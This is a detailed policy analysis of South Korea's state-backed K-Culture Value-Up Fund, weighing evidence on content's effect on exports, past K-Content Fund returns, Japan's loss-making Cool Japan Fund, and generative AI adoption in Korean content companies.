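The complaint about costs is well founded. *K-콘텐츠에서 G-콘텐츠(Global-Contents)로*, a 2024 study by the research arm of the accounting firm 삼일PwC, found that surging production costs had left broadcasters without a profit. Korean streaming services were still losing money, large studios had thin margins, and even companies with hits had very uneven profits.

Studios want richer investors because costs are high, but high costs alone don't justify state investment. A drama that loses money for a broadcaster will usually lose money for a public fund too. Extra money could even raise costs further if studios use it to compete for the same few star actors and writers.

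The argument about rights is stronger. Samil PwC found that more producers were handing their IP to global platforms in return for a fixed margin, while a long slump left Korean media companies with less to invest. In an invented example, a drama costs 20 billion won to make, and a platform pays the studio 22 billion won and keeps all the rights. The studio earns 2 billion won whether the drama flops or becomes a hit. If it had raised the 20 billion won elsewhere, it could have kept the rights, sold the drama country by country, and licensed a game or a sequel.

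But the fixed margin also protects the studio from losses. If the studio kept the rights and the drama brought in only 12 billion won, the studio would lose 8 billion, which could bankrupt a small company. A fund can help by sharing that loss. Even after a fund buys shares in the studio, though, the studio can still sell all rights to its next drama to a platform. None of the reported terms of the K-Culture Value-Up Fund forbids this.

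Officials are considering schemes that deal with rights more directly. The head of the Korea Creative Content Agency (KOCCA), the state body that supports the industry, has proposed a "Korean production committee", in which related companies would invest together and the agency would coordinate who owns what. Japanese publishers, broadcasters and toy makers have long financed animation in a similar way. 전자신문's *'K'의 지속 기반, 콘텐츠 진흥의 문법을 다시 짜려면* (2026) also reports that the president promised, on a visit to France in September, to look at SOFICA, a French scheme that channels private savings into film.

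### Can Korea build a Disney?

In its plans for the second half of 2026, the culture ministry emphasises "super IP", its term for stories and characters that a company designs from the start to work in many products. *南韓瞄準2030文創大國 「超級IP」驅動400兆韓元目標* (吳, 2026) reports that the world's 50 largest licensors include 32 American companies and seven Japanese ones, but no Korean ones. Merchandise sales reached about $62 billion for Disney's characters in 2024 and $8.4 billion for Hello Kitty.

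Merchandise sales overstate the profits from licensing, because much of that money goes to manufacturers and shops. The famous characters are also old. Mickey Mouse dates from 1928 and Hello Kitty from 1974. A venture fund that has to sell its stakes within about a decade can finance the start of such a business but will probably miss most of the income.

The ministry wants state-backed investors to put at least 3 billion won into each project, up from about 1 billion, and to choose large IP and work aimed at foreign markets. At that minimum, 100 billion won would fund at most 33 projects instead of about 100. Each project would get a more realistic budget, but the fund would depend more on a few of them succeeding. The government also plans to extend its tax credit for video and webtoon production to publishing, games and music, which would help companies that get no money from investment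 funds.

Asia Economy's *Ministry of Culture to Expand K-Content Investment* reports that the ministry presented its 2026 budget as a way to create more content like *KPop Demon Hunters*, which an American studio, Sony Pictures Animation, made for Netflix. Frozen gimbap, a rice roll that appears in the film, sold out abroad, according to Asia Economy's *A 10% Increase in K-Content Exports Boosts K-Food by 166 Billion Won*. Korean food companies therefore gained from a film that no Korean company owned. The government has reason to support any popular work about Korea if it wants to sell more food, but to favour Korean owners if it wants the country to earn licence fees.

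### Does popular culture sell other Korean goods?

If culture does help sell other goods, the government has a good reason to fund some of it. A studio earns nothing when its drama helps another company sell lipstick, so private investors ignore that benefit and finance too few dramas. But a venture fund is an awkward way to fix this, because its manager doesn't earn anything from the lipstick either.

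The newest estimate comes from the Korea International Trade Association (KITA), an exporters' organisation. Its researchers studied monthly exports to four countries from July 2021 to June 2026. They measured K-pop by views on YouTube Music's global top 20 and drama by hours watched on Netflix's global top 10. They then estimated how exports respond when views or hours come in 10% above what was expected for the month. 김 (2026), in *K-콘텐츠 인기 10% 오르면 소비재 수출 1.7%↑*, gives these results:

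| Country | More popular by 10% | Exports | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mexico | K-pop | Cosmetics | 1.7% at once, 1.6% after three months, 1.3% after six |
| Germany | K-pop | Cosmetics | 1.6–1.7% at once |
| Germany | K-drama | Cosmetics | 1.6% after two months |
| Vietnam | K-drama | Cosmetics | 0.7% at once |
| Vietnam | K-drama | Household goods | 0.5% at once |
| Vietnam | K-drama | Food | 0.5% after two months |
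| Japan | K-drama | Food | 0.4% after three months |

The headline figure of 1.7% is for cosmetics in the most responsive markets, not for consumer goods in general, as the headline of 김's article suggests. The title of an article on the government's website, *Global boom in K-dramas, K-pop raises beauty, food exports* (Yoon, 2026), is worded even less cautiously and doesn't limit the claim to any country.

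An older, more influential estimate comes from the Export-Import Bank of Korea's research institute, which in 2022 compared exports of content and of consumer goods, including cosmetics, processed food and IT devices, from 2006 to 2020. Using regression, it estimated that an additional $100 million in content exports was associated with an additional $180 million in consumer-goods exports. The link was stronger outside the Chinese-speaking markets, and stronger for K-pop, broadcasting and film than for other content. Yoo's *When K-Content Exports Increase, Consumer Goods Exports Nearly Double Together* reports the study, but the title is confusing because consumer-goods exports rise by nearly twice as many dollars as content exports do, which doesn't mean they double. The culture ministry has used the figure to make its case for content, as Asia Economy's *K-Content Export Value Surpasses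 Home Appliances, Secondary Batteries, and Electric Vehicles* shows.

A third study, from the state-run Korea Culture and Tourism Institute, suggests a smaller effect. In May 2026 the institute published an index of Hallyu, or the Korean Wave, based on exports of video and music. The study used a distributed lag model, which lets a change in one year affect later years. Asia Economy's *A 1% Rise in Korean Wave Index Boosts Cosmetics Exports by 0.08%* reports that a 1% rise in the index was associated with a 0.082% rise in exports of related consumer goods.

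The institute's estimate can be converted roughly into the bank's terms. The index stood at $2.65 billion in 2024, so 1% of it is $26.5 million. Consumer-goods exports in 2025 were between $27 billion and $45.6 billion, depending on the definition, and 0.082% of that is $22 million to $37 million. Each extra $100 million of video and music exports would therefore be associated with about $84 million to $141 million of extra consumer-goods exports. That is well below the bank's $180 million, even though the institute counted only video and music, where the bank found the strongest link.

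The institute credits Hallyu with 13% of the growth in consumer-goods exports over 15 years. Asia Economy's *After Listening to K-pop, People Buy Ramen* puts Hallyu's share of growth at 21% for farm products and processed food, 7% for cosmetics and 31% for foreign visitors. The share for cosmetics is lower than for food because other factors made cosmetics exports grow much faster, even though both respond to the index about equally (0.076% for cosmetics and 0.073% for food).

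### Why exports that rise together prove little

Two kinds of export can rise together without either causing the other. As incomes grow in Vietnam, for example, people there can afford more streaming and more face cream. Someone comparing only the totals would see both rise and might conclude that streaming increased face cream sales. This is a particular problem for the Export-Import Bank's estimate, because sales of almost everything Korea exports grew between 2006 and 2020.

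Politics can also affect both content exports and sales of other Korean goods, such as cosmetics. After a dispute over an American missile system in 2016, China restricted Korean entertainment and stopped group tours to Korea. Sales of cosmetics to Chinese customers could fall along with content exports, even if Korean dramas had no effect on demand for cosmetics.

Cultural exports can help sell other Korean products, and marketing those products can also promote cultural exports. Nongshim, the company behind Shin Ramyun noodles, hired the girl group Aespa for a global campaign whose advertisements passed 200 million views in 40 days. The campaign was meant to sell noodles, but it also made the group better known.

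KITA's method solves part of this problem by looking at months when a song or drama did better than expected, which avoids crediting culture with steady growth in both. But a surprise can still have another cause, such as a concert tour sponsored by a cosmetics brand. The response in Mexico is also suspiciously fast, because a shop that notices new demand has to reorder, and the Korean supplier has to ship the goods, all in the same month. Online sellers who send parcels by air could manage that, but other exporters probably expected the hit and had already planned their shipments.

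Chance may also have contributed. Four countries, five product groups and two kinds of content make 40 combinations, before counting the different delays. If the researchers tested them all at the usual 5% threshold, about two would look significant even if culture had no effect.

Chang and Lee (2018), in *Cultural Preferences in International Trade*, concluded that exposure to Korean culture raises demand for Korean goods. They combined data on exports of Korean television shows to 136 countries from 2001 to 2014 with detailed data on exports of goods, then compared different products within the same markets. This helps separate the effect of the shows from that of rising incomes or a trade deal, which would affect many products. The comparison relied partly on women spending more time watching the shows, since a drama should have the largest effect on demand for the things its viewers buy.

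The effect is therefore probably real, but it doesn't explain most of the boom. Beauty exports rose 34.6% in the year to 19 November 2026, while food exports rose 9.3%, according to The Korea Herald's *S. Korea's consumer goods exports hit record high amid Korean culture boom* (2026). The institute estimates that the two respond about equally to culture, so something else must explain why beauty did so much better. KITA itself has offered an explanation that doesn't depend on K-pop. It credits the growth of new firms and the spread to new markets for nearly quadrupling the number of cosmetics companies that export at least $50 million a year over the past decade, according to 이데일리's *‘5000만달러 이상’ 화장품 수출기업 10년 새 4배 늘었다* (2026).

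Exports of cultural content and consumer goods don't always rise and fall together either. In 2023, Hallyu-related content exports fell 6%, while consumer goods and tourism recovered (Asia Economy's *Last Year, Total Hallyu Exports Increased by 5.1%*). This is only weak evidence against a link between the two, because a 12.1% fall in game exports caused the decline, and games are less likely than dramas to feature Korean food.

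Some official figures don't measure foreign demand. KOCCA estimated in March 2026 that 10% more content exports would add 166 billion won to food production in Korea. It used an input-output table, which records what each industry buys from the others. When a studio makes more films, for instance, it orders more meals for its crew, and the caterer buys more rice. The estimate doesn't include noodles bought by a viewer in Texas, though press coverage presented it as proof that content sells Korean food.

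### Streaming, software and the trade deficit

The government's case would be weaker if Korean production came to depend on foreign services. Figures from the Bank of Korea, the central bank, show that Korea already pays far more for foreign software than it earns from its own. In the first half of 2026, trade in computer and mobile software copyrights, which includes fees for foreign AI services, ran a record deficit of $2.84 billion, up from $2.31 billion in the previous half-year. Trade in multimedia copyrights, which includes streaming subscriptions, went from a $290 million surplus to a $40 million deficit, according to Xinhua's *S. Korea's knowledge services deficit widens in H1* (2026).

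The multimedia deficit is small enough that a few good licensing deals could reverse it, but it illustrates the problem with selling rights outright. Korean subscribers pay a foreign platform every month, while a studio that sold its drama outright is paid once. Trade in cultural and leisure services is doing better, with its surplus rising from $530 million to $720 million.

The software deficit is about 70 times as large, and cultural companies' use of AI could add to it. When a Korean studio subscribes to an American video generator, the fee counts as an import. If the software replaces work the studio used to buy from Korean artists, money that used to stay in the country leaves it. The overall trade balance improves only if the studio uses AI to earn more abroad than it pays in fees. Those earnings may appear under a different heading, so the software deficit could grow even when the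 overall balance improves.

The culture fund is too small to make much difference. If the AI content companies in the AI and IP fund received only the 25 billion won minimum and spent a fifth of it on foreign AI services, that would be 5 billion won, or less than $4 million at the late October exchange rate, spread over several years. Spending across the whole industry matters much more. Korean content companies had sales of 151 trillion won in 2022, and if they spent just 0.5% of that on foreign AI every year, the total would be about $570 million a year, a tenth of the current annualized software deficit. The central bank's category covers all kinds of software, so it is unclear how much of the current deficit comes from AI.

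### What counts towards the target?

According to 吳, the government wants K-culture to reach 400 trillion won in sales and $110 billion in exports by 2030. The ministry still cited 300 trillion won when it presented its 2026 budget. 김 (2026) reports in *K콘텐츠 펀드 7318억의 명암* that critics of the higher target point to slow sales growth in the content industry itself.

These totals depend on a broad definition. An earlier plan, from June 2024, covered content alone. *韓国コンテンツ産業の現在地を語る*, from Japan's trade promotion agency JETRO, gives that plan's 2027 targets as 200 trillion won of sales and $25 billion of exports, up from $13.2 billion in 2022. Content exports had reached only $14.9 billion by 2025, according to 이데일리's *한류 콘텐츠 수출, 연간 149억 달러 규모…1위 게임·2위 음악* (2026). To meet the 2027 target, they would have to grow by about 30% a year, compared with around 4% a year since 2022.

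Even "content" is broader than it sounds. The official industry figures include advertising and knowledge information services, as KDI, a state research institute, explains. The available measures of exports differ even more:

| Measure | Billion dollars | Includes |
|---|---:|---|
| Content exports, 2025 | 14.9 | Games, music and other content |
| Hallyu exports, 2025 | 19.0 | Content, consumer goods and tourism, as far as researchers credit them to Hallyu |
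| Customs consumer goods, 2025 | 27.0 | Beauty, food, fashion, albums and books |
| KITA consumer goods, 2025 | 45.6 | Food, household goods, cosmetics, clothing and medicines |
| K-culture target, 2030 | 110.0 | Content, food, beauty, tourism and possibly more |

The Hallyu figure comes from a study for the culture ministry, described in ContentGrip's *Study finds Hallyu exports hit $19B as AI personalization grows fandoms*. 吳 gives the 2030 export target as 160 trillion won of "cultural content". This is almost certainly the $110 billion K-culture target converted at about 1,455 won to the dollar, since content exports alone would have to grow more than sevenfold to reach it.

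Exports of content and KITA's consumer goods totaled about $60 billion in 2025, including medicines, which have little to do with culture. Without tourism, which would add to the total, these exports would need to grow by nearly 13% a year to reach $110 billion by 2030. Cosmetics exports are growing much faster than that, so the government could get a long way towards its target while Korean film and drama stagnate, and so meeting it would be poor evidence that the culture fund had worked.

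KOCCA is adapting to the broader definition. Its September 2026 strategy extends support for content to food, beauty and tourism, with IP at the centre, according to 杉本 (2026), *韓国コンテンツ振興院（KOCCA）、新グローバル戦略発表*.

### How large is the fund beside other public spending?

The culture fund is a small part of what the state spends on culture, and a tiny part of what it plans to spend on AI. The ministry's figures below come from its 2026 budget proposal:

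| Programme | Billion won |
|---|---:|
| Ministry support for AI in game production | 7.5 |
| Ministry support for AI content production | 23.8 |
| Ministry support for streaming productions | 39.9 |
| Public money in the K-Culture Value-Up Fund | 80 |
| Export-Import Bank commitment to two funds | 300 |
| Ministry's whole content budget | 1,610 |
| Homegrown AI model, requested for 2027 | 4,700 |
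| Ministry's whole budget | 7,796 |

The ministry's 50 billion won contribution to the fund is about 0.6% of its proposed 2026 budget. The ministry's two AI programmes total 31.3 billion won in one year, more than the 25 billion won that the fund's managers must invest in AI content companies over several years. Half of that 25 billion is supposed to be private money. A small studio that wants to try AI is therefore more likely to get help from the ministry's ordinary budget than from the fund.

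최 reports that the government has proposed 32% more for the K-Content Fund in 2027. Figures for the ministry's total budget and AI programmes that year are harder to find.

The Export-Import Bank's money could matter more to K-culture companies, but it is hard to tell how much they will get. In September 2026 the bank committed 150 billion won to venture funds and another 150 billion to private equity funds, hoping to reach 1.2 trillion won with money from other investors. The venture half is for AI and K-culture, while the private equity half is mainly for companies in advanced industries that are expanding abroad, according to *수은, 초혁신 성장동력 펀드에 3000억원 출자* (문, 2026). The venture half alone is nearly twice the public money in the K-Culture Value-Up Fund, but the bank's managers might put most of it into AI infrastructure, which also qualifies.

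The science ministry has asked for 4.7 trillion won for a homegrown AI model, almost 60 times the public money in the culture fund. The request is part of a 9.4 trillion won AI budget proposal for 2027. The Korea Herald's *Science ministry to inject $3.49 bl for AI model* (2026) reports that the ministry wants to match the world's leading models and avoid dependence on other countries, but hadn't settled the details. If Korean studios adopted such a model, some of the fees they now pay abroad would stay in the country. But they would need a reason to switch, and a model that is good at reasoning or writing code won't necessarily be good at making a drama.

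## Have state funds for culture worked before?

Korean state funds for culture have recently made good money on games and lost money on most other things. The best evidence comes from 19 funds in the culture ministry's older investment programme, the K-Content Fund, that closed over the five years from 2022. It's harder to tell whether the loss-making investments had other benefits, such as stronger companies or more exports, because officials mostly cite the number of projects rather than what happened to them.

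### The K-Content Fund

The K-Content Fund consists of two accounts in the Korea Fund of Funds, one for culture and one for film, so like the K-Culture Value-Up Fund, it isn't a single fund. The ministry puts money into the accounts each year, and Korea Venture Investment Corporation, which runs the Korea Fund of Funds, chooses private managers to form new funds with that money. 최 reports that the state supplies 60% of the money in both accounts.

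The plan for 2025 gives an idea of what the programme buys. These were the targets, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Culture Establishes 600 Billion Won K-Content Fund* (2025):

| Category, 2025 | Target, billion won |
|---|---:|
| IP | 150 |
| Content exports | 150 |
| General culture | 120 |
| New technology content | 75 |
| Main film investment | 39.6 |
| Content development (promising young companies) | 25 |
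| Low and mid-budget Korean film | 20 |
| Animation | 20 |
| Total | 599.6 |

The ministry was therefore already investing in IP and new technology before it announced the AI and IP fund. The IP category was 50% larger than the new fund, though several managers presumably shared the money. Most earlier culture funds held only about 50 billion won each.

The programme's yearly target was 695 billion won in 2024. It dipped in 2025, then rose to 731.8 billion won in 2026, which 김 describes as a record. For 2027, the government has proposed raising the ministry's contribution by 32%. The ministry's whole budget would grow by 22.6%, to 9.63 trillion won, according to Financial News' *MCST's 2027 Budget Proposal Reaches KRW 9.6345 Trillion* (2026), so investment would make up a larger share of the ministry's spending.

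*박홍근 "AI가 콘텐츠 판 바꾼다…도약 기회로 적극 뒷받침"* (김, 2026) reports that the government plans a record 2.2 trillion won of policy finance for content in 2027. The government has tied the increase to generative AI, which is radically changing how companies make content. Policy finance usually includes loans and guarantees as well as investment, so most of that sum may not go through a venture fund.

### What the 19 funds earned

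The National Assembly Budget Office, which analyses government spending for parliament, reviewed the returns as part of its work on the 2027 budget. 최 gives them as internal rates of return (IRRs). An IRR is the constant yearly rate at which the money invested would have to grow or shrink to produce the money that came out.

The calculation is simple when there is one payment in and one payment out. If 100 won grows at 23.78% a year for five years, the result is 100 × 1.2378⁵, or about 291 won. At a loss of 26.34% a year it is 100 × 0.7366⁵, or about 22 won. The last column of the table does the same for each category:

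| Category | IRR | 100 won after five years |
|---|---:|---:|
| Games | 23.78% | 291 |
| Korean film | −4.05% | 81 |
| Broadcast drama | −6.83% | 70 |
| Low and mid-budget film | −9.24% | 62 |
| Early production | −10.61% | 57 |
| Global content | −16.23% | 41 |
| Drama | −26.34% | 22 |

Only games and part of a general cultural industry category made a profit. Drama and broadcast drama had very different results, which suggests that individual managers' choices mattered as well as the type of content.

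Real funds invest over several years and get money back in pieces. The IRR is then the rate r at which all the payments, each divided by (1 + r)ᵗ, add up to zero. Here t is the number of years between the start and the payment, and money going in counts as negative and money coming out as positive.

Drama has the worst yearly rate of return, but it may not have lost the largest share of its money, because a drama can pay its investors much sooner than a stake in a company can. If the drama funds had their money out for only two years, an IRR of −26.34% would leave 54 won of every 100, compared with 41 won in an early production fund after eight years at −10.61%.

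The ministry and the Budget Office didn't disclose the size of each fund or what it bought. Without the sizes, we can't tell from the table whether the 19 funds made or lost money overall. On the five-year assumption, 100 won invested in the six losing categories became about 56 won on average. If games received a fifth of the money and the losing categories shared the rest equally, the gains on games would just cover the losses. If games received only a tenth, the whole group would have lost about a fifth of its money.

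This is also how the K-Content Fund can have made a profit overall even though most categories lose money. One success like Krafton can cover the losses from many failures, but a programme can't count on finding another.

There are other reasons to be careful with the table. It covers nineteen funds in at least eight categories, only two or three per category on average, so one flop or hit could decide a category's result. Many of these funds would have been investing when the pandemic closed cinemas, and most of their decisions came before generative AI was much use in production. The table leaves out funds that are still running, which could hold unsold winners as well as stakes nobody wants. It would also help to know what ordinary Korean venture funds earned over the same years, since a bad period for the whole market would make the culture funds look worse than they were.

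The losses in drama and film are still real. They are unsurprising given the industry's thin margins, and private investors know about them. In 2025 the ministry, worried about shrinking investment in Korean film, dropped a rule that made film funds invest a quarter of their money within a year of forming. The rule was meant to get money to producers quickly, but a manager who has to spend quickly in a weak market may have to accept poor projects.

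### What did the losses pay for?

Unlike a private fund, a state fund could lose money on dramas and still be worth having if it created companies that survive, kept rights in Korean hands or increased exports.

The ministry has some evidence for this defence. By late 2023 the programme had put 3.2 trillion won into 5,168 projects, and 52.1% of the companies it backed were less than three years old, according to Asia Business Daily's *K-Content Fund Increased by 100 Billion Won*. Private investors often avoid companies that young, so the programme reached some of the companies that find it hardest to raise money. But the figures don't show how many of the companies are still in business, what rights they own, what they export, or how many would have found the money elsewhere.

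A hypothetical example shows roughly what the state pays for such benefits. If a drama fund of 100 billion won, with 60 billion from the state, got back 22 billion, the state would lose about 47 billion won and private investors would lose about 31 billion of their 40 billion. The fund would have put up to 100 billion won into drama production, less the manager's fee. A grant programme with the same cost to the state could have supported only about 47 billion won of production.

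The fund looks like the better deal for the state in that comparison only because private investors paid for much of the production and lost their money. They are unlikely to do so again, so the next fund would need a larger public share or some protection for investors against losses, and either would bring its cost to the state closer to that of a grant. If dramas help sell Korean cosmetics and food, the wider economy may recover some of the money, but only through dramas that wouldn't have existed without the fund.

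Some of the losses may come from difficulty selling stakes rather than from bad investments. In 2023 the industry asked the ministry for secondary funds, which buy existing stakes from other investors, and for funds that finance mergers and acquisitions. Both would give managers more potential buyers. But a secondary fund could hide losses if it used new public money to buy old stakes for more than they were worth.

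A fund can also fail by leaving its money uninvested. South Korea's AI Innovation Fund, a separate state programme of just over 400 billion won, had invested only 12.9% of its money by the end of June 2026. Three of its eight sub-funds had made no investments and another hadn't finished raising money, according to 서울신문's *4000억 AI혁신펀드 87% '낮잠'… 3곳은 투자 0원* (2026). New funds always start slowly and careful managers shouldn't rush, but AI products change so fast that a company that needs the money now may have no use for it in two years.

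### Money gathers around a few big titles

The culture ministry and KOCCA held a forum on the content industry in June 2026, with a session on finance. 김 (2026), in *K콘텐츠도 자본 쏠림 가속…"100억 클럽, 메가 IP만 남았다"*, reports that capital for Korean content is increasingly going to a few very large properties. The headline quotes a claim that only the "10 billion won club" of "mega IP" is left. This club seems to mean projects or companies able to raise at least that much.

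This view comes from one forum and may not describe the whole market, but it fits the returns. If most dramas and films lose money, a cautious investor will look for a famous webtoon or game whose fans are already likely to pay for an adaptation. 김's July article on the K-Content Fund reports that some analyses place content outside the top 20 fields for investment overall. The state is therefore putting record sums into an industry that private investors rank low, while the remaining private money goes to the safest titles.

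Concentration can be a reason for a state fund if its managers back good small studios that others overlook. It can be a reason to doubt the fund if they buy into the same famous properties as everyone else, because that would mostly push up the price, benefiting the owners but producing little extra content.

The ministry's plans favour big titles. Its emphasis on super IP and its minimum of 3 billion won per project would steer fund managers away from small studios. Up to late 2023, the K-Content Fund invested an average of about 620 million won per project, a fifth of that minimum. Larger investments may well produce better returns, but the ministry could then less easily defend the programme by pointing to the young companies it has helped.

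### Why Japan is closing its Cool Japan Fund

Japan has also invested state money in cultural exports, through its Cool Japan Fund. Industry minister Ryosei Akazawa said on 4 December 2026 that Japan would close the fund within about two years instead of letting it run until March 2034, according to Japan Today's *Japan to scrap loss-making Cool Japan Fund ahead of schedule* (2026). The fund had accumulated losses of 54 billion yen by the end of March.

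Japan's government and private companies set up the Cool Japan Fund in November 2013 to increase foreign demand for Japanese goods and culture, including anime, food and fashion. It has raised 151.3 billion yen, of which 140.6 billion, or 93%, came from the state. *End of the Line for Cool Japan Fund?* (2026) says the fund has injected 204 billion yen into 83 projects. That figure matches the amount the fund had approved, but it had paid out 158.8 billion, according to a July 2026 report by Japan's industry ministry and the fund, *修正後計画の進捗状況*.

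The losses had been building for years and stood at 30.9 billion yen in March 2022, when the industry ministry began a major overhaul. Managers started reviewing investments monthly instead of quarterly, and the fund tied its investment staff's bonuses more closely to results. The ministry's *改革工程表2021を踏まえた投資計画の進捗状況* shows that losses reached 39.8 billion yen in March 2024 and fell slightly to 38.3 billion a year later. The fund then lost 15.7 billion yen in one year and missed its target of keeping total losses to 42.6 billion.

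Bad sales account for surprisingly little of the total:

| Source of the accumulated loss | Billion yen |
|---|---:|
| Running costs since 2013 | 26.2 |
| Write-downs on investments not yet sold | 25.8 |
| Completed investments, after dividends from other funds | 2.0 |
| Total | 54.0 |

Japan's fund got back 54.4 billion of the 59.9 billion yen it had put into the 34 investments it had exited. Over an average holding period of 5.6 years, that is a loss of roughly 2% a year, smaller than in any of the losing categories in Korea's table. But the comparison makes Japan's fund look better than it was, because it leaves out running costs and the investments hardest to sell. The fund had already written down the investments it still held in March by about a quarter of their cost.

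Running costs equaled about 16.5% of all the money the fund had paid out, so its investments needed to gain that much to break even. The costs included 11.1 billion yen for staff and 6.3 billion for taxes. A Korean venture fund has similar costs, since a manager's fee of 2% a year would come to 16% of the fund over eight years.

#### What went wrong

A panel of experts examined the Cool Japan Fund in the second half of 2026. It held the industry ministry responsible for the design of the system, and the ministry and the fund jointly responsible for how it was run, according to AdverTimes.'s *巨額赤字540億円を抱えて廃止…クールジャパン機構「甘すぎた」投資判断の実態* (2026). The panel found that the law allowed too wide a range of investments and that officials hadn't properly considered whether buying stakes was the right way to help. The fund also kept investing heavily without setting limits on each deal based on its risk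 and the fund's size.

The portfolio supports the first complaint. In the year to March 2026 the fund agreed to back a used-car platform in Southeast Asia, an online insurance seller in Malaysia, a luggage storage service for tourists and a fund buying shares in Shimadzu, a maker of scientific instruments. The fund's largest investment was 14 billion yen, more than 9% of its capital, in Spiber, which makes new textile fibres. That investment contributed to the write-downs before the fund sold its stake in June 2026.

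South Korea's definition of K-culture is almost as broad. The minimum investments in AI and IP companies should keep part of the new programme closer to its purpose than the Cool Japan Fund was. But the reported terms don't limit how much a manager can put into one company, although venture fund contracts often do.

The panel also said the fund often backed projects that private investors were unlikely to finance, and that "many such projects have struggled to achieve profitability," Jiji Press reports in *Expert Panel to Propose Abolition of Cool Japan Fund* (2026). An industry ministry official said private companies already had the projects that could make money, so the fund's policy aims conflicted with its need for profit from the start, according to 설 (2026), in *日 문화 세계화 사업 '쿨재팬' 4779억 적자 안고 13년만에 폐지*.

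A Korean fund manager has the same problem, but more protection against bad projects. The Cool Japan Fund chose most of its investments itself, and private shareholders supplied only 7% of its capital. Private investors are supposed to supply 47% of the K-Culture Value-Up Fund, so they would have more reason to object to a bad deal. But they may also object to funding a risky studio that the government would like to help.

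The Cool Japan Fund did meet its official policy targets. By March 2026, 9,915 companies had used the services of businesses it had backed, well above a milestone of 7,037 set for 2029. Each yen it invested had attracted 2.5 yen of private investment and loans, against a target of 1.8. But a company can use a service without exporting more, and private investors may have planned to invest anyway. The ministry decided to close the fund despite these numbers, which is a reason not to give too much weight to the 5,168 projects in Korea.

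#### What Japan is doing instead

The Cool Japan Fund will make no new investments and will sell its 37 remaining holdings in three groups, according to *【詳報】クールジャパン機構廃止へ。37投資先の出口戦略と責任の所在、支援政策「8つの示唆」* (杉本, 2026). The panel wants the fund to immediately sell investments with little prospect of improvement. The fund has up to about two years to decide how to sell those that are worth more than they cost and are still likely to grow. Selling quickly saves running costs, but buyers who know the fund has to close may offer less.

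Japan's industry ministry plans to keep supporting cultural exports but rely more on subsidies and tax breaks for investment, although the details are still open (杉本, *経産省、コンテンツ政策を「出資」から「補助・税制」へ*, 2026). The government is considering raising its content budget from about 55 billion yen a year to around 100 billion (オオツ, *経産省、クールジャパン機構を廃止へ 次の一手は5000億円コンテンツ補助金 海外作品ロケ誘致に15億円*, 2026). The cost of a subsidy is known in advance, but the state has no stake to sell if the project becomes a hit.

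While the fund was losing money, annual overseas sales of Japanese content roughly tripled in ten years to 5.8 trillion yen (Yokota, 2026, *Overseas Sales of Japanese Content Tripled in Ten Years to ¥5.8 Trillion*). In more than 12 years, the fund paid out a total of less than 3% of that annual figure, so it can't have caused much of the growth. The K-Culture Value-Up Fund is also small relative to its industry, so it wouldn't cause much of the industry's growth either.

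### Does state venture capital help companies?

There is more research on state venture capital in general than on culture funds. *The Effects of Government-Sponsored Venture Capital* (2015), by Brander, Du and Hellmann, is the best-known international comparison. It covers 25 countries and compares companies that had only private venture investors, only government-backed investors, or both.

Companies with both government-backed and private investors raised more money than those with private investors alone, and much more than those with government-backed investors alone. They were also more likely to list on a stock exchange or find a buyer, mostly because they had more money. Markets with more government-backed venture capital also had more venture-funded companies and more investment per company, which suggests that the state didn't simply replace private investors.

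This is encouraging for a Korean programme that requires private money, but the comparison is inexact. In the K-Culture Value-Up Fund, one manager invests public and private money together, whereas a company with two separate investors gets two opinions and perhaps two sets of contacts. The study also covers venture-backed companies in general, and a takeover or listing is a poor measure of success for a fund that invests in a single film.

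Cumming and MacIntosh's *Crowding Out Private Equity* (2006) came to a much less favourable conclusion about Canada's labour-sponsored funds. These funds sold shares to ordinary savers, who received generous tax credits for buying them. The credits were meant to increase the supply of venture capital, but the paper found that the funds displaced so many other investors that the total supply probably fell.

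This kind of crowding out works through prices. If investors expect a stake in a game studio to be worth 10 billion won in five years, a private fund that needs 15% a year can pay at most about 5 billion won for it. A subsidised fund whose investors accept 5% can pay about 7.8 billion. The private fund either loses the deal or pays too much, and its investors become less willing to back another fund. They may also stay away because they can't predict how much subsidised money will arrive, so private investment can fall by more than the subsidised funds add.

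Korean culture funds are less prone to this because their private investors get no reported tax credit or special protection, so they have no reason to accept a low return. The public investors might accept one, but they don't set the price of each deal. The danger is greatest in the popular part of the market. If several state-backed managers have to buy IP by a deadline and only a few mega IP owners are selling, the managers can drive up prices even though private investors get no subsidy. The risk is lower in early production, where there are few private investors to crowd out.

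#### When better companies get the money

All such studies have to account for selection bias. Investors try to choose companies that would do well anyway, so companies with state money may outperform those without it even if the money made no difference.

For example, imagine 200 studios, half of them strong and half weak. Without help, 40% of the strong studios and 10% of the weak ones succeed. A state fund backs 80 strong studios and 20 weak ones, and its money makes no difference to any of them. Of the 100 studios with state money, 34 succeed. Of the 100 without it, 16 do. The fund appears to have more than doubled the chance of success, but the gap exists only because it backed more of the strong studios.

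The study by Brander, Du and Hellmann could have overstated the benefit of having both government-backed and private investors, since a company that convinces two investors is probably better than one that convinces only one. The study also found that markets with more government-backed money had more venture investment overall. That result doesn't depend on which companies got the money, but governments may also expand their programmes when a market is already growing.

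A fund can also look worse than it is because of the companies it selects. If the state mainly backs young studios that private investors have rejected, many will fail even when the money helps them. This could partly explain the K-Content Fund's poor result in early production.

A better test would compare studios that narrowly won an investment with those that narrowly missed out, since they should be similar in quality. Researchers could then see which studios survived, what rights they kept and how much they exported. The K-Content Fund has invested in more than 5,000 projects, so it should have enough cases for this comparison if its managers kept records of the proposals they turned down.

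## What does AI do in the making of Korean culture, and do audiences accept it?

Korean studios now use generative AI for backgrounds, creatures and visual effects, and a few have generated almost entire films with it. People still write the scripts, choose which generated clips to keep and, in most productions, do the acting. The savings look large for films with many effects, although most of the figures come from the companies. Audiences have so far shown little interest in films that studios promote as AI films. They seem happier with AI characters they can talk to, such as those on Scatter Lab's platform Zeta.

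### How many companies use AI?

KOCCA found that 32.1% of content companies used generative AI in the fourth quarter of 2025, DigitalToday reports. Games led with 70.0%, followed by animation with 51.6% and advertising with 40.9%. Among the companies that used AI, 62.7% used it in content production and 43.7% in planning. Only a third of them, or about 11% of all content companies, had adopted it company-wide.

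The agency published these figures on 30 April 2026 in a report that combines business surveys with data from listed companies (Asia Business Daily's *Last Year’s Content Industry Revenue Hits 161 Trillion Won*). Neither article gives the number of companies surveyed. KOCCA's survey for the first half of 2025 covered 2,513 companies and found that 20.0% used generative AI, up 7.1 percentage points in six months (Asia Business Daily's *One in Five Content Companies Utilizes Generative AI*). In a random sample of that size, chance would rarely shift a 20% result by more than two points, so the growth is almost certainly real. Use grew especially fast in video, from 3% to 30%, according to Financial News.

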